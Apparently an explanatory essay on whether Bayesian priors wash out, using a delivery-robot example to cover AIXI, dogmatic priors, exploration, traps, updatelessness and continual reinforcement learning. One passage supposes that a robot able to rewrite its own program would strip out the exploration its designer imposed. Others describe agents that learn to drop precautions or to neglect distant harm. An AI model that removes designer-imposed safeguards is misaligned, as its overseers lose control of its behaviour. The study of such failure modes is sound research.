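
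More clicks may not always be stronger evidence of a weak bridge. Acemoglu and colleagues give a similar example, in which inspectors are looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that something was wrong with the instruments.

The extent of the problem depends on how improbable the agents think surprising frequencies are. In one central case, Acemoglu and colleagues find that agreement is fragile if the probabilities agents assign to these frequencies fall off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if they fall off as fast as in a normal distribution. They also show that the agents' beliefs can stay close for a long time before drifting apart, so a long period of agreement doesn't prove that the agents will keep agreeing. What a customer wants is hidden from an artificial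 agent in much the same way as the state of the bridge, since the agent sees only what the customer says and does.

### An agent's certainty about itself

Even if the agent's prior meets every condition so far, the theorems show only that the agent itself assigns probability 1 to converging to the truth. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this is a defect in Bayesianism as a theory of rationality, because it obliges agents to be arrogant ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). A Bayesian agent has to be certain that it will converge to the truth on any question the data would eventually settle, however badly its prior fits the world.

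Suppose the robot is trying to work out whether the river will one day stop flooding for good. Whatever it has seen so far, a long enough dry spell would make it more than 90% sure that the floods are over, and some run of mornings with floods would make it less than 10% sure. The river could then stay dry until the robot is more than 90% sure, flood until it is less than 10% sure, and keep alternating like this for ever. In that case the floods never end, but the robot never settles on that answer, even though it was certain at the start that nothing like this would happen.

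Belot shows that every Bayesian agent has infinitely many such sequences, and that for agents who are open-minded in a certain sense they are *typical*. This is a topological term and doesn't describe how probable a sequence is. Roughly, whatever has happened so far, events can always continue in a way that makes the robot fail again. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of problems for which convergence is typical, but also shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it isn't.

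In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) reject this use of topology as self-defeating, because it requires extreme opinions itself. In a topologically typical record, the frequency of floods never settles, so a robot guided by typicality would have to be certain of this beforehand. This is a good reason not to expect typical sequences. But there are still sequences on which the robot fails, and although rivers don't respond to a robot's beliefs, a person who wants to fool it might.

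The philosopher Adam Elga replied to Belot by questioning *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. The convergence theorems depend on this rule. A Bayesian who doesn't require rational agents to follow it can allow an agent to doubt that it will find the truth, and so avoid the charge of arrogance.

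Savage's axioms don't require countable additivity either, so they don't guarantee that priors wash out. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that two agents can satisfy all the axioms, have compatible priors and still disagree forever. Their opinions may match on every finite record and differ only about the infinite future, so no data can settle the disagreement. Someone who uses Elga's reply therefore can no longer offer the merging theorem as a general guarantee. This matters little for the delivery robot, because two robots that agree on every finite record will take the same road every morning.

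Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, asks when a Bayesian agent's beliefs are guaranteed to converge, rather than when the agent is merely certain that they will. He finds that this requires the prior probabilities of what the agent learns to stay above some positive number. A robot watching a river learns an ever longer record of floods, and the prior probability of any particular record normally shrinks towards zero as the record grows. To meet Nielsen's condition, the robot would have to assign a positive prior probability to the exact infinite record it will see.

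### A river that changes

The doubts about infinite records matter less in practice than the assumption that the flood rate is constant. After 1,000 mornings with 200 floods, the optimist's estimate is 201/1,010, or just under 0.2. Then a dam upstream fails, and the rate jumps to 0.6. After m more mornings, the estimate is

(201 + 0.6m) / (1,010 + m),

which reaches 0.3 only when m is 340. An optimist that had just arrived in town, with no data, would need 7 mornings. For almost a year, the experienced robot takes a road that averages 40 minutes when the hill takes 25, and it loses 85 hours. The pessimist's absurd prior cost it five.

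In this case the old data cause the harm. The robot needs about one new morning to outweigh every three old ones, so after 10,000 days of data the delay would be about nine years. The pessimist needs about 313 mornings to change roads, and its estimate is never more than 0.008 from the optimist's. The two estimates have converged but are both wrong, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Both robots treat mornings as *exchangeable*, which means that the order of the floods doesn't affect their estimates. After 1,340 mornings with 404 floods, the optimist's estimate is 0.3 whether the floods were spread evenly or half of them came in the last 340 days. In the second case, a person looking at the record would see at once that floods had become more frequent, but the robot's model can't represent a change in the flood rate.

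If the rate never changes again, the estimate will eventually approach 0.6, and the long-run guarantee will hold. If the rate keeps switching between 0.2 and 0.6 every thousand days, the estimate will settle near 0.4. Once it does, the robot will take the hill road every day, even during the thousand-day stretches when the river road is better.

Allowing the rate to change in the robot's model fixes this problem. Suppose the robot knows that the rate is either 0.2 or 0.6, and thinks there is one chance in a thousand each night that it switches. The robot then never becomes too sure of the present rate. After a dry spell, it puts the odds on 0.6 at about 1 to 500. It should take the hill road once these odds pass 1 to 3, because the probability of a flood is then above 0.3. Each flood triples the odds and each dry morning halves them, so when the rate jumps to 0.6 the robot changes roads in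 about two weeks instead of 340 days.

The drawback is some false alarms. After a dry spell, five floods in a row will send it over the hill even if nothing has changed. But the washing-out argument applies again here and works well, because it doesn't need an accurate figure for how often the rate switches. If it puts the chance of a switch at one in a million each night instead of one in a thousand, it still changes roads in about a month.

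It works because the robot's model already includes the right kind of change. If the rate moves to 0.4, the evidence fits both rates on the robot's list about equally well, and the robot will switch back and forth between the roads even though the hill road is clearly better. A simpler repair is to count only the last 100 mornings, which moves the robot to the hill road about 25 mornings after the jump to 0.6. But the right number of mornings to count depends on how fast the river changes, so the designer has to make an assumption about that too.

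### A prior over every computable hypothesis

One could allow for every kind of change instead of guessing which kinds to include. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in the 1960s, and Hutter's AIXI uses a version of it. The prior is a mixture of every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Each hypothesis has a weight of roughly 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. The mixture includes a constant flood rate, the mill's timetable and a jump on day 1,000.

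Suppose the true hypothesis has a program of K bits. The mixture then gives any record at least 2^−K times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. From this one can derive a limit on the agent's errors. On each morning, take the squared difference between the mixture's probability of a flood and the true probability. The expected total of these squares, over all mornings for ever, is at most

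K · (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35K.

If K is 100, the total is at most 35. Since an error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, the robot can expect to be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 mornings. The limit holds for any computable truth, changing or not, but it doesn't determine when those mornings come. The failed dam would not be much of a problem. If a program needs 20 extra bits to describe the jump from 0.2 to 0.6, the mixture would assign equal probability to the jump and to an unchanged rate about 36 days after the jump.

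This is the best general answer to the worry about priors, but it still requires assumptions. The length of a program depends on the programming language. For any true hypothesis, there is a language in which its program is a thousand bits longer, which adds about 350 to the limit on the total error. The mixture also leaves out any hypothesis that no program can express. Sterkenburg and de Heide say that an agent can't include every possible truth in its prior, "not even in theory".

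The larger problem is that nobody can compute the mixture. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computable substitute can learn to predict as wide a range of environments. For any program that predicts floods, there is a possible river that stays dry whenever the program gives a flood a probability of at least one half, and floods whenever it gives less. The program's forecast is off by at least 0.5 every morning, yet the river's behaviour is computable, because running the program determines it. So every robot that anyone can build has a prior that leaves out some computable rivers, and its designer has to choose which.

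Even an agent that could compute the mixture would have trouble using it to maximise expected utility. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc proved that, with a prior of this kind, an unbounded utility function and some further assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This happens because short programs can describe enormous numbers. The robot loses one unit for each minute of travel, and a few dozen characters are enough to describe a gate that stays shut for 10^(10^100) minutes. Longer hypotheses get smaller weights, but the delays they describe can grow much faster than the weights shrink, so the weighted losses don't shrink and their sum has no finite value. This is true of both roads, so the robot can't compare them by expected utility.

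Hutter avoids the problem by keeping rewards within a fixed range and adding them up over a limited number of steps. The robot's designer could likewise cap the delay that counts. If the cap is one day, the robot will treat a parcel that is a year late the same as one that is a day late. If the cap is a billion minutes, or about 1,900 years, a one-in-a-million chance that the river road holds the robot up for that long adds 1,000 minutes to the road's expected time. The robot will go over the hill because of that small probability, which comes from its prior and may be corrected only slightly by decades of ordinary mornings.

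## Do priors wash out when the agent's own choices decide what it observes?

Both robots in the last example looked at the river every morning, whichever road they took. Now suppose a robot can check the river only by taking the river road. It believes the road floods nine mornings in ten, so it expects that trip to take 55 minutes and goes over the hill, which takes 25. It learns nothing about the river that way, so it makes the same choice the next morning. The river road actually floods two mornings in ten and would take 20 minutes on average, so the robot loses an average of five minutes a day for as long as it works in the town.

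The merging theorem still holds here. The robot correctly predicts everything it will see, a 25-minute trip over the hill every day. It is wrong about what it would see if it did something else, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

### What a trial is worth

This robot is short-sighted because it compares only today's trips. A maximiser that looks further ahead also counts the value of what it could learn from a trial. Suppose the robot thinks there is one chance in eight that the flood rate is 0.2, and seven in eight that the road is under water every morning. A flood tomorrow is then 90% likely, as before, and a trial takes 30 minutes longer than the hill on average. But with probability 0.1 the road will be dry, which would rule out permanent flooding and save the robot an average of five minutes on every later morning. If N mornings remain after the trial, the expected saving is 0.1 ×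 5 × N = 0.5N minutes, so the trial is worth making when N is more than 60.

A robot with a year's work ahead will therefore try the river road. If it meets a flood, its probability that the rate is 0.2 drops to one in 36, and a second trial is worthwhile only if more than 305 mornings remain. After a second flood, a third trial is worthwhile only if more than about 1,530 remain, so this robot tries twice at most. At the true rate, the chance of two floods in a row is 4%, and a robot that meets them will avoid the better road permanently. By its own probabilities, it is right to stop. Good's theorem doesn't help it, because the theorem applies to free evidence and the robot must risk a flood to learn more.

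### AIXI and its prior

Hutter's AIXI is an extreme case of this kind of foresight. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and output observations and rewards between 0 and 1. It weights these programs as in Solomonoff's prior. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because a policy's expected reward already includes any later reward that an informative action makes possible.

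*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher average reward across environments weighted by the prior, though AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. The strength of this result depends on the prior, which in turn depends on the choice of programming language. For an agent that only predicts, that choice adds only a fixed amount to the limit on total error. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the effect of the choice isn't limited in this way for an agent that acts.

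### The dogmatic prior

Their main example starts with any prior of AIXI's kind and any computable policy, for instance "always take the hill road". Call the agent's original mixture of environments ξ. Leike and Hutter add one imagined environment, ν. While the agent obeys the policy, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. The first time the agent disobeys, the reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. (These weights may add up to less than 1, since only their ratio matters.) The share of ν is then

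1/(1 + ε),

which is 0.99 when ε is 0.01.

Whatever the robot sees when it goes over the hill each morning has the same probability under ν and ξ, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. The share of ν therefore stays at 0.99, however many mornings pass.

Suppose a 10-minute trip earns a reward of 1 and a 60-minute trip earns 0, so that the hill road earns 0.7. Obeying is worth 0.7 under both ν and ξ. Disobeying is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099. The robot will try the river road only if the reward it expects from the hill road falls to about 0.01. Leike and Hutter call such a prior a *dogmatic prior* because the agent follows an arbitrary doctrine for fear of punishment.

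The share of ν can be much smaller and still have this effect. Suppose the robot knows that the river road earns 0.8 if ν is false. With a share p for ν, trying the road is worth 0.8(1 − p), which exceeds the hill's 0.7 only when p is below one eighth. A share of 13% is therefore enough to keep the robot on the hill if it never falls.

Foresight helped the earlier robot because a failed trial spoiled only one morning. Here a failed trial spoils every later morning too, so looking further ahead increases both what the agent could gain from a trial and what it could lose. Extreme short-sightedness can prevent the problem. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly in a binary sequence. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, the prospect of later punishment can't deter it, and it succeeds at the task. With a longer horizon, a dogmatic prior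 can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, when tossing a coin would get half.

Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. Suppose a robot thinks a fresh coin toss each morning decides whether its steering is reversed, so that "river" may take it over the hill and "hill" to the river. Both commands then have the same expected result, and the robot can't learn anything about tomorrow's toss from today's. The indifference prior scrambles every action in this way for all the steps the agent cares about. Every policy is then optimal, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties.

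### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Some other computable environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes the given policy's action and 0 forever to any other agent, so the rival does worse there.

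In the robot's table of dry and flooded mornings, taking the hill road dominated taking it with a pointless five-minute stop. If the table had a column for every computable environment, the robot would be rewarded for stopping in at least one of them. Wald's theorem could support only an instruction to avoid dominated policies, and that instruction would then exclude nothing.

Another argument that AIXI is optimal uses Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which weights environments by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score by definition if it has the same prior as the measure. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior. Measures with different priors may therefore rank the same agents in opposite orders. Leike and Hutter conclude that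 AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of prior. *From AGI to ASI* still bases a formal definition of intelligence on AIXI and treats AIXI's incomputability as the main difficulty. Unlimited computing power would remove that difficulty, but the ranking of agents would still depend on the prior.

### Are these priors too contrived to matter?

Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the programming languages behind their examples unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural language would be. Markus Müller tried to rank languages by how readily they simulate one another and found that the calculation has no solution. Admitting only languages with short translations to and from a standard language would not exclude every dogmatic one. Running ordinary programs in the dogmatic language takes only log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up,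 which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the dogma is simple. By the formula in the last section, seven extra bits add about 2.4 to the limit on a predictor's total squared error, but they can also keep an agent choosing the wrong actions for ever.

A milder problem affects every prior of AIXI's kind, not only contrived ones. Laurent Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent that gives weight to all computable environments learns to act optimally in all of them. Leike (2016) explains the reasoning in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a familiar action pays 1/2 every time, while checking the alternative takes several steps and pays almost nothing. If the agent kept checking forever, it would learn to predict each check's poor result accurately, and it would know that the familiar action pays more. So it eventually stops checking.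 In another environment that is identical up to that point, the alternative pays 1 from then on. The agent stops checking there too, so it never discovers the difference and keeps collecting 1/2.

Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*. If the council raises the river road above flood level a year after the robot's last trial, the robot will not find out. It may well have considered the possibility but judged it too unlikely to justify another trip.

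An important exception is a Bayesian agent that considers only environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where it can get from any state to any other, and that looks further and further ahead as time passes. This agent does learn to act optimally, because each new round of exploration takes up a vanishing share of the future it cares about. With a fixed horizon, even this agent can get stuck in a dogma.

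### Exploring more than the prior recommends

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximised its own expected utility. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, calls an agent *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of some class, the value of its policy from now on approaches the best value it could achieve from now on. A weaker version of this standard requires this only on average over time, so the agent can keep exploring as long as it does so less and less often. Lattimore and Hutter add exploration to an agent like AIXI so that it meets the weaker standard in all deterministic computable environments, and they prove that no computable agent can meet the weaker standard in all of those environments.

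*Thompson sampling* is a simpler method. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Suppose a robot has the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, and the river road is better in half of the remaining 1%. About one draw in 200 will then send it to the river. When the threatened punishment doesn't come, the probability of ν drops to zero. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments that the prior covers, meaning that its expected shortfall goes to zero.

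Another agent, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and lowers that threshold over time. A cruder method is to act at random a small fraction of the time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds random exploration to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions, and proves that the resulting agent is close to optimal, within a margin that depends on how often it explores. An earlier proof for Self-AIXI relied on unjustified assumptions. Random exploration can fail if it declines too fast, because some features of an environment may appear only at ever longer intervals.

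All these agents sometimes act against their own expected utility. In an example adapted from Leike, a robot knows a road that is nearly as fast as any road could be. It also knows that one of 100 unexplored roads is slightly faster and the other 99 are dead ends. A maximiser that isn't extremely patient stays on the familiar road. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others before it finds the fast one. A designer who distrusts the robot's prior may think this exploration worthwhile, but the robot, judging by that prior, would not. If a robot with a dogmatic prior could rewrite its own program, it would remove the exploration. The success of these methods therefore does little to defend expected-utility maximisation, since they work by overriding it.

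### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Exploration is safe only if the agent can recover from what it tries. Leike describes an agent facing two gates, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, with no way to tell them apart beforehand. Whatever policy the agent adopts, there is an environment in which it loses all future reward at the first step and can't use what it learns.

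Asymptotic optimality does not reveal this, because it compares the agent with the best policy available from its present position. As *AIXIjs* (2017) points out, every policy is asymptotically optimal once the agent is in a trap. A robot lying at the bottom of the river meets the standard, since no policy would earn it more reward.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assume that an agent can't secure almost the maximum reward for ever. They prove that if the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, it must keep trying everything for ever. For any event, including the agent's own destruction, it is then certain that either the event will happen or the agent will lose the ability to bring it about. If each crossing of a weak bridge has a 1% chance of dropping the robot into the river, its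 chance of surviving 300 crossings is about 5%, and spacing the crossings further apart only delays its destruction. The robot can escape destruction only if it ends up where it can no longer reach the bridge or any other fatal hazard, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always return to where it was. Leike uses a weaker assumption, that mistakes become recoverable as time goes on. With suitable discounting, an asymptotically optimal agent's average loss per step then shrinks to zero. Leike's assumption is reasonable for floods, which delay the robot by 50 minutes, but not for a collapsing bridge.

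Where there are traps, a dogmatic prior may even be the right one to have. If the river road really does destroy robots, a robot that never tries it is right, but its records look exactly like those of a robot whose fear is groundless, however much data each collects from the hill. The decision to risk the river road therefore depends on the same prior we hoped the data would correct.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person who knows the town. The more Mentee expects to learn from letting the mentor take control for a while, the more likely it is to do so. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs to hand over control. In a simple test environment with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But Mentee is only guaranteed to match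 the mentor, so if the mentor has always been afraid of the river road too, Mentee may never discover that the road is safe.

### Universal agents in a world of other agents

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend AIXI to agents that are part of the world they predict. Such an agent forms beliefs about whole universes that include itself, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth, even when other agents keep learning and changing. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee optimal action. They give the dogmatic prior as one reason AIXI may never come to act optimally, and suggest adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a remedy.

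Their main result about behaviour is only that groups of these agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to *its own beliefs*. Suppose two robots both avoid a narrow bridge because each believes that the other would ram it there. Neither ever sees the other on the bridge, so they can stay in this equilibrium for ever, even if both are wrong.

### Agents that keep to their original prior

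Some decision theorists want an agent to rely on its original prior even more than AIXI does, because of cases like this one from Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he gives the agent $1,000 if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. Once the agent has seen heads, it has nothing to gain by paying. An *updateless* agent pays anyway, because it always follows the policy that was best according to its prior.

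In most problems, an updateless agent acts the same as a Bayesian agent that updates, because the latter does what it planned to do from the start. They can act differently when the agent's reward in one situation depends on what it would do in another. An updateless agent can then lose reward because of possibilities it knows to be false. Suppose a robot's prior gave a 1% chance to starting work in another town, where the council rewards robots for what they would do in this one. For each morning on which the robot would take the hill road here, the council grants it the equivalent of 1,000 saved minutes. Under the prior, taking the hill road gains an expected 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 minutes a morning and loses 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Once the robot starts work here, an agent that updates rules out the other town and takes the river road. The updateless robot takes the hill road every morning, even though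 it knows it will never receive the council's reward.

The prior also contains councils that favour the river road, but it would be a coincidence if they exactly balanced the others, just as it would be if an action's unforeseen effects exactly cancelled out.

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a partial remedy. It addresses the worry that an advanced AI might commit itself to a policy while still unaware of something important. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include that possibility, then considers which commitment it would have made with the revised prior. This would help a robot that had never thought of by-laws, but not one whose prior gave the imaginary council too much weight from the beginning. To correct that weight, the agent must also be willing to revise its prior after thinking about what makes a prior reasonable, which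 some defenders of the proposal allow.

Soto objects that open-mindedness does not remove the underlying trade-off. In the example of the two robots at the narrow bridge, a robot that gives way whenever the other is committed to going first encourages the other to commit. Each therefore has a reason to commit before it learns anything about the other, and if both do so, they collide. Letting its actions depend on new information helps a robot in some encounters and makes it exploitable in others, and Soto sees no general rule for telling these encounters apart. A framework he developed with Abram Demski, a defender of open-minded updatelessness, did not settle what the agent should update on.

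Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent does not need to avoid information, because learning, for such an agent, means responding to what it sees in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but adds that the agent's prior still determines which information may affect which actions. This seems right, since an updateless robot can adopt the policy "try the river road and see" only if its prior already favoured that policy. A robot with a dogmatic prior would have rejected it from the start.

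## Does reinforcement learning assume a world that does not change?

AIXI allows for environments in which anything in the past can affect what happens next. Researchers who build learning systems for real computers usually start from a simpler model, the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

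Suppose the river in the delivery robot's town floods with probability 0.1 after a dry morning and 0.6 after a flood. The river still floods on a fifth of mornings, but a robot that remembers whether it flooded yesterday can do better than always taking the river road. That road takes 15 minutes on average after a dry morning and 40 after a flood. If the robot takes it only after dry mornings and otherwise goes over the hill, it averages 17 minutes instead of 20.

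The aim is to maximise the expected value of the discounted return,

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With finitely many states and actions, there is always a best policy, and we can find it by solving an equation for the value V of each state:

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ · sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)].

The value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of the states that action is likely to lead to. Once an agent has the best policy, it has nothing more to learn.

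The river in this model changes from day to day, but the probabilities 0.1 and 0.6 stay fixed. A designer who worries about the dam upstream can add its condition to the state, with a small chance that it fails each night, and can do the same for any other foreseen change. In the extreme case, the state could be the robot's entire history, and every environment would then fit the definition. But no history occurs twice, so the robot could never learn about a state by returning to it. The model therefore allows the world to change, as long as the rules of change stay the same and the agent meets similar states often enough to learn from them.

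### The charges against the model

Lehman and colleagues call reinforcement learning "time-blind". Their most important criticism is that most versions of the theory don't distinguish the environment an agent trains in from the one it will work in. Such an agent may learn to drop any precaution that never helped in training. If charging takes time and no training trip lasted longer than 60 minutes, a well-trained robot will leave with 60 minutes of charge. Its battery will run out the first time a warden turns it back near the end of a flooded road. Engineers can vary the training, for instance by adding noise to the sensors or changing the flood rate, but they have to think of the variations themselves, and practice with noisy river readings doesn't prepare a robot for a new by-law.

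Another objection is that discounting makes an agent neglect distant harm. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. Suppose the robot makes one trip a day and can save a minute on each by driving hard, but this wrecks its motor after 1,000 days and puts it out of action for a week, or about 10,000 minutes. After discounting, the saved minutes add up to about 100, while the lost week counts as less than half a minute. The robot will drive hard unless the breakdown would put it out of action for more than four years.

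Raising γ to 0.999 reverses the choice, because the discounted savings are then about 630 minutes and the discounted loss from the breakdown is about 3,700. Lehman and colleagues note that a higher γ also makes returns more variable and learning slower. Some algorithms maximise average reward instead of discounting, but they usually rely on the assumption that the agent can recover from any mistake. These are serious problems for engineers, but they don't count against expected utility, because the discount factor is part of the utility function. A designer who cares about day 1,000 but uses the lower γ has written down the wrong utility function.

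The same reply works for their complaint that expected reward ignores variation. Two taxis both take 40 minutes on average, but one varies by 5 minutes either way and the other by 20. A reward of −1 per minute gives them the same expected reward. A passenger whose train leaves in 50 minutes prefers the first taxi, and a utility function that gives 1 for catching the train and 0 for missing it represents her preference.

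Training usually consists of separate *episodes*, each with a fresh start, and Lehman and colleagues object that the real world has no such boundaries. Suppose a short cut over a weak bridge saves the robot a minute but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping it into the river. In training, a fall ends the episode with a penalty of 60 minutes, and the next episode begins with a new robot. The average penalty per crossing is only 0.06 minutes, less than the minute saved, so the robot learns to take the short cut. In the town nobody replaces the robot, and its chance of surviving 1,000 crossings is about 37%. Here, too, a designer who foresees the problem can fix it, by training on one long episode or by making the penalty reflect the loss of a robot.

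Lehman and colleagues argue that *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn, still assumes a fixed distribution, even though it appears to prepare a robot for changes nobody foresaw. The designer trains the robot in thousands of simulated towns so that it learns to adapt to whichever town it is in, but the distribution of towns is now fixed, as the distribution of mornings was before. The best policy is to make a few trips that reveal which type of town this is and then carry out a solution learned in training. The objective does not reward an ability to cope with a type of town that was missing from the simulations.

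This is true of the objective, but a robot with limited memory can't store a separate solution for each of a million towns. It may score better by learning general methods, and some of these may work in towns unlike any it has seen. Lehman and colleagues mention that large language models learn from examples in their prompts, an ability that emerged without anyone training for it directly. So their argument shows that training doesn't guarantee the ability to handle new problems, but not that training won't produce it.

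### The unfamiliar mushroom

Lehman and colleagues illustrate the problem of novelty with an agent that decides which mushrooms to eat. In training, it has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness. When it finds an unfamiliar variety, its neural network will still produce an answer, because it does so for any input, but the training gives no assurance that the answer is sensible. Lehman and colleagues think the agent should leave the mushroom alone, even if each of the mushroom's features resembles those of edible ones.

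An expected-utility maximiser may well agree. Suppose eating a safe mushroom is worth +1, eating a deadly one −100, and leaving it 0. If p is the probability that the mushroom is safe, eating it has expected utility

p − 100(1 − p) = 101p − 100,

which is positive only when p is above 100/101, or about 99%. The agent doesn't need a separate rule of caution, because the payoffs already make it cautious. It goes wrong if its network gives this mushroom a 99.9% chance of being safe, since eating then has an expected utility of about 0.9. The fault lies in that confident probability for a novel case and not in the formula.

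A little doubt about the network would correct the mistake. Let q be the probability that the mushroom belongs to a new variety to which the training doesn't apply, and suppose one new variety in five is deadly. The probability that the mushroom is safe is then 0.999(1 − q) + 0.8q, which falls below the threshold when q is above about 4.5%.

However, this defence doesn't explain where the doubt should come from. Both q and the one-in-five figure are the kind of number the agent lacked when it tried to add a catch-all state to its table. A detector for unusual inputs could help set q, but a new mushroom may differ from a familiar one only in a detail that the detector has no basis for weighting heavily.

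Training doesn't reward this doubt either, because two networks that agree on every mushroom in training earn the same return, even if one is confident about new varieties and the other is wary. Which one training produces depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it favour some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well.

The example also assumes that the agent can safely leave the mushroom. If the agent is starving, so that leaving the mushroom is worth −50, it should eat whenever p is above 50%. Similarly, stopping may not be safer for a car that meets something strange on a motorway. As Lehman and colleagues stress, an agent can recognise that a situation is new without knowing how to handle it.

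### Learning that never stops

One way to handle a changing world is to let agents keep learning. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) criticise the usual practice of training a policy, freezing it and retraining it when its performance drops. They favour *continual reinforcement learning*, which David Abel and colleagues defined as the class of problems in which the best agents never stop learning. Checkers is outside this class, because a program that has solved it gains nothing from further experience.

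Whether a problem belongs to the class depends on what the agent can represent. In the river example, the flood rate switches between 0.2 and 0.6 every thousand days. A robot that always takes the river road averages 30 minutes, and one that always takes the hill road averages 25. A robot that adapts to each change after about two weeks averages a little over 22.5. A robot with a 2,000-day calendar can learn the cycle once and then stop learning, but a robot without one has to keep adjusting, even though the river follows a fixed rule in both cases.

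Behdin and colleagues list four ways the world can change around an agent after its release. The agent's own actions may change it, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes. It may change by itself, as when machines wear out or seasons pass. The people in charge may change the goal, and the agent may face situations that never came up in training. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a frozen policy eventually fails, while an agent that continues learning keeps up with the change.

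They also describe two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers update the model on users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. The updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, the system that matches drivers with passengers learns from each outcome, which raised revenue by over $30 million a year. Neither result separates the benefit of continuing to learn from the benefit of learning from real users at all, but both show that continual learning can work at scale.

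These systems make many small decisions and soon find out how each one went. Behdin and colleagues restrict their argument to cases like these, where a trustworthy reward signal is still available after release. A robot can use that signal to learn that its motor is wearing out. The mushroom-eater can't learn in time, because it gets the reward only after eating the mushroom. Lehman and colleagues are mostly worried about an agent's first encounter with something new, and continual learning helps only from the second encounter on.

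Safety is a further difficulty, because engineers can test a frozen policy thoroughly before they release it but can't do this with one that changes every two hours. Behdin and colleagues answer that a frozen policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend constant monitoring with an older policy in reserve. That may suffice where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly.

Michael Bowling, who worked out what the reward hypothesis requires, thinks the theory of reinforcement learning has to change. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) call four of the field's foundations "antithetical" to continual learning: the Markov decision process, the search for an optimal policy, the expected sum of rewards as the measure of success, and test environments made of episodes. Estimating an expected return requires running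 the same situation many times, which an agent in the real world can't do because it can't go back to the start.

Their alternative compares the agent with modified versions of itself in the situations it actually reached. For a modification such as "take the hill road whatever you had planned", the *deviation regret* is the average, over all times t so far, of

(expected return from t onwards with the modification) − (expected return from t onwards without it).

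An agent is *hindsight rational* for a set of modifications if this regret approaches zero or less in the long run for every modification in the set. Suppose a robot learned to take the river road during the first thousand days and then stopped learning. On the switching river its trips average 30 minutes, and the modification would reduce that average to 25. If we count only each day's trip, its regret is 5 minutes a day, which it can reduce only by changing its behaviour.

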